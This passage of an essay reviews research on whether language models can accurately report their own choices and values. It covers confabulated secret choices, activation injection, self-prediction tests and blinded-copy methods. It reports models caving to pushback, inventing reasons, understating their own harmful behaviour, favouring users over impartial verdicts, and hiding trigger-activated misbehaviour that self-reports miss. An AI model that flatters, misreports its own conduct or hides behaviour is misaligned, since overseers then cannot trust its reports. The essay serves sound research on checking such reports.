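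In another condition, the user correctly said which answer the model had picked, but added that the other was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models Wu tested properly in this condition, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. A developer who relied on such models as annotators would have to keep any hint of an opinion out of the conversation.

### A secret choice that was never made

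Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what models say when, unlike Wu's, they have no real choice to report. The experimenter gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", but software filled in that reply. The experimenter later asked each model which option it had chosen.

A model with fixed weights has only the text so far to work from. That text was identical every time the game reached this stage, so the model couldn't have settled on option 3 in one game and option 7 in another before being asked. Yet when asked in repeated games, it named options spread over all ten. When asked for a reason, it justified the option it had just named.

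The models answered consistently when a secret choice really existed. When the instructions named option 8 as the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% probability. If the instructions also supplied a reason for the choice, the models gave that reason. After naming an option at random, a model stuck to it about 99% of the time as long as its answer stayed in the conversation.

Yifan Luo and colleagues (2026) questioned models at several points in a guessing game and interpreted the changing answers as a drift in belief. Shkolnikov's results change how to read that finding. The answers barely drifted when a choice had been set, but drifted just as Luo's had when no choice had been set and the model therefore had no belief to change.

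The people who explained the wrong photograph had chosen a different one, but the models explained a choice that had never taken place. A reader could not have discovered this from the models' answers.

Shkolnikov is the only author and tested two models, but the experiment's main point depends more on how language models work than on the statistics. It applies to choices that differ between conversations, because only the text can store those. A model that wrote private notes before replying "DONE" could have recorded a real choice in them. A value learned in training would be in the model's weights, which are the same in every conversation, so a report about that value could still have a basis.

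### Describing what training put there

Several experiments have given a model a new tendency and then asked the model about it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues explain in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although none of the training examples included that description. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions another of Betley's models, which had learned from examples of insecure code and could write "The code I write is insecure".

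Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can also report how much weight they give to different things, which is closer to what it means to have values. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, for things like ceiling height and floor area. The character chose the option with the highest total

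w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is how much of that feature the option has. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights.

Both models learned to choose much as the characters would. In separate conversations, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each feature. The correlation between the weights they reported and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without the training did little better than guessing, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations to about 0.75 for the other half.

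Bem's man works out that he likes brown bread by noticing how often he eats it. These models could not have done that, because no choices were in view when they gave their reports. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether introspection explains the reports' accuracy, and they note that Betley's training may have instilled the matching self-description along with the tendency. In that case, later training could change the tendency without changing the description.

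A model can also learn to act on a preference without learning to report it accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose according to randomly generated preferences, but their reports of those preferences tended to be wrong in a consistent direction. Only a model with 32 billion parameters reported its preferences accurately, and it did so without being trained to report them.

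*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that training one very small adjustment to a model is enough to produce such reports. However, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points to evidence that the reports get worse when the behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. Self-reports would therefore be least useful for finding such hidden misbehaviour, which is where developers most need help.

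### Planting a thought

Nobody can check what a person says they are thinking against the thought itself. But researchers can measure and alter a language model's activations, the numbers inside the network that change as it processes text.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice ideas planted in their activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that went with a word such as "dust", added that pattern while the model was answering a different question, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the word about 20% of the time. It usually reported noticing before it had written anything related to the word, so in those cases it couldn't have been inferring the answer from its own text. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed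 to notice an injected thought.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had planted the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, the model called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a story about why bread had come to mind. Planting the pattern after the forced reply didn't have this effect.

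The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before it replied, something DeepSeek-R1 did not show in Wu's experiment. But an experimenter could still make the first model claim it had chosen a word that it hadn't, and give reasons for choosing it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the planted words demonstrate introspection. A model might detect only that something is unusual, not that anyone has altered its activations. They added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a word and left its activations alone. Four open models often reported this as a planted thought, even when the instructions explained the difference. Outside researchers can't alter the Claude models' activations, so Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiment.

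Other evidence is divided too. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same and found that its reports changed accordingly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. It cites one study in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use internal information, and another in which models' grammar judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

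Even the favourable results show very little about whether a model can report its values accurately. A model that can detect that the concept "dust" is active in its processing one time in five may still be unable to predict whether it would tell a user an unwelcome truth.

### Comparing what models say with what they do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in situations that test for problems such as caving in to pushback, misusing tools and lying under pressure. They used nine sets of tests and nine models, and ran three of the models both with and without a reasoning step.

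In each test, a model estimated how often it would misbehave in different situations, and the researchers compared its estimates with how often it did. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The figures are average correlations between the estimates and the model's real behaviour.

| What the model had to go on | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
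| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models did no better when asked about themselves. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour slightly better (0.35) than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model a record of how it had behaved in similar situations, but a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better predictions from the same record.

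Models behaved alike on some tests, but on the tests of whether they follow company policy, most of the reliably measured variation was specific to each model. The models therefore had distinctive behaviour to predict, but they failed to predict it. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at predicting how their own behaviour differed.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself, rather than about AI in general, was to lower its estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, estimated that it would never give up a correct answer when challenged, although it sometimes did.

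These findings seem inconsistent with Plunkett's, but the tasks were very different. Plunkett's models had just learned clear-cut preferences about flats and refrigerators, and nothing in their training encouraged them to deny liking high ceilings. Developers do train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, so a model asked whether it lies under pressure will probably give the answer its training favours.

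Researchers have also compared models' stated values with their choices more directly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes two 2025 studies, by Shen and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, that found substantial gaps. It also cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that how consistent a model's values seem depends strongly on how one asks.

A choice between two descriptions can be little more than a statement, since it has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore required models to carry out the tasks they chose. The 20 models, from ten companies, had similar preferences among questions and kinds of work. When models have similar preferences, a generic description of an AI assistant will fit any of them fairly well, so an accurate self-report isn't necessarily a sign of self-knowledge.

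### Four checks

Researchers can copy a model, ask one copy what it values, and put the other to work for a year, which nobody could do with the father on the night before the job offer. They can also delete the record of what the model did and ask again, and look at its activations while it answers.

Models' reports are also less reliable than people's in other ways. The father has missed birthdays because of his choices, and his wife and sister have watched him make those choices for years. A model's reply also depends partly on chance, because the software usually draws each word at random from the likely ones. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models sometimes gave a false answer despite having rated the true one as more likely. A researcher should therefore ask the same question many times or read the probabilities directly.

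The simplest check is to ask a model about a value before and after it acts. The two answers should come from separate copies, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it, as Kumaran's experiments showed. If the answers differ, something in the conversation has shifted what the model says. Matching answers prove less, because the model may have given a stock answer both times.

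Researchers can also delete the essay, the choice or the code from the conversation and ask the model again. GPT-4o's warmer opinion of Putin would disappear if the essay were deleted. Plunkett's models passed this test because they never had their choices in view. If a model still states the value, the statement must come from the weights or the remaining instructions, but training may have taught the model to state the value without teaching it to act on it.

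A harder check is to change the record of a choice and see whether the stated value changes with it. Wu did this by attributing the opposite choice to models. For example, a model that has given a frank answer might read a transcript in which it flattered the user. If it then says that it values kindness over frankness, it is probably inferring its values from the transcript. But a model may also agree with a false claim to please the user, so it would be better to edit the transcript and have nobody comment on it. Researchers can also use training to change the model's actual tendency, as Plunkett did. A trustworthy report should change when the tendency changes, but not when only the transcript does.

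Finally, researchers can compare the model's report with the choices it makes when nobody has mentioned the value. As with the father, they need many such choices, preferably with little else at stake. They should also check whether the report predicts this model's choices better than a description of AI in general would, since Blandfort and Pawar found that most of their apparently good results failed some test of this kind. Even if the report passes, the model may behave differently outside the test.

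### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Hiding the act works because a copy of the model can be run with no information about it. Telling a model to ignore something works much less well.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions mentioned the person's race and gender, and others left them out. The researchers measured how far each model's answers with these details were from its answers without them. The figures are in log-odds, where a difference of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

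| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they would have given without the extra information. The models became somewhat less biased between groups, but they were bad at working out what they would have decided without it. A model asked "what would you value if you hadn't just done this?" might do just as badly.

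Christian and Mazor therefore let the models send questions to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, the models did so only about a quarter of the time, and their questions sometimes revealed the person's gender. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer, both models nearly always followed it, and their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models sometimes overruled the copy when a user's interests were at stake. In a second experiment, they judged 60 disputes in which the user was one side, such as an argument between flatmates about washing up. The copy saw both accounts but didn't know which was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

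Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards the user, which goes a little too far. The models had the copy's impartial verdict in front of them, but they replied with a single word, and the same bias that distorted their first judgements could have distorted how they treated the verdict. The method does let anyone read what the copy said and see that the model departed from it, which nobody can do for a judge who promises to disregard a piece of evidence.

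The same method would suit questions about values. A researcher could ask a fresh copy of a model how much frankness matters compared with kindness, show the answer to a copy that has just flattered someone, and see whether that copy accepts it or finds a reason why its own case was different.

### When training has already changed the value

A fresh copy has the same weights as the original. If training has already changed what a model values, the copy has changed too.

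Suppose annotators slightly preferred flattering answers, so training led a model to give honesty less weight against pleasing the user. Asking about its values before and after an act won't reveal this change, because it happened before both questions. Hiding the act or altering the record won't reveal it either. The model might report its new priorities accurately and choose in line with them, and it would then pass all four checks. That result would be correct, because the checks test whether the model's report is true now, not whether its values used to be different.

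Developers need the earlier model to find the change. If they have kept its weights, they can ask both versions the same questions and give them the same choices. The psychologists who studied students' views on spanking had only the old ratings, but developers can keep questioning the earlier version.

Developers comparing the stated values of an earlier and a later version of a model should ask about particular cases as well as principles. A model can cite a principle while acting against it, as models did in the studies by Howe and Carroll and by Khursheed, so both versions might endorse "avoid harm" and disagree only about whether a shiv is harmful. If they do disagree, the earlier version isn't necessarily right, since developers often train a model to change how it behaves.

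Plunkett could train a model to describe itself accurately because the researchers had chosen the weights and knew which reports were correct. For most of a model's values, nobody knows which reports are correct. Blandfort and Pawar instead tried training a model on records of its own measured behaviour. The model got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed how it behaved, so its new self-description partly described the model as it was before the training.
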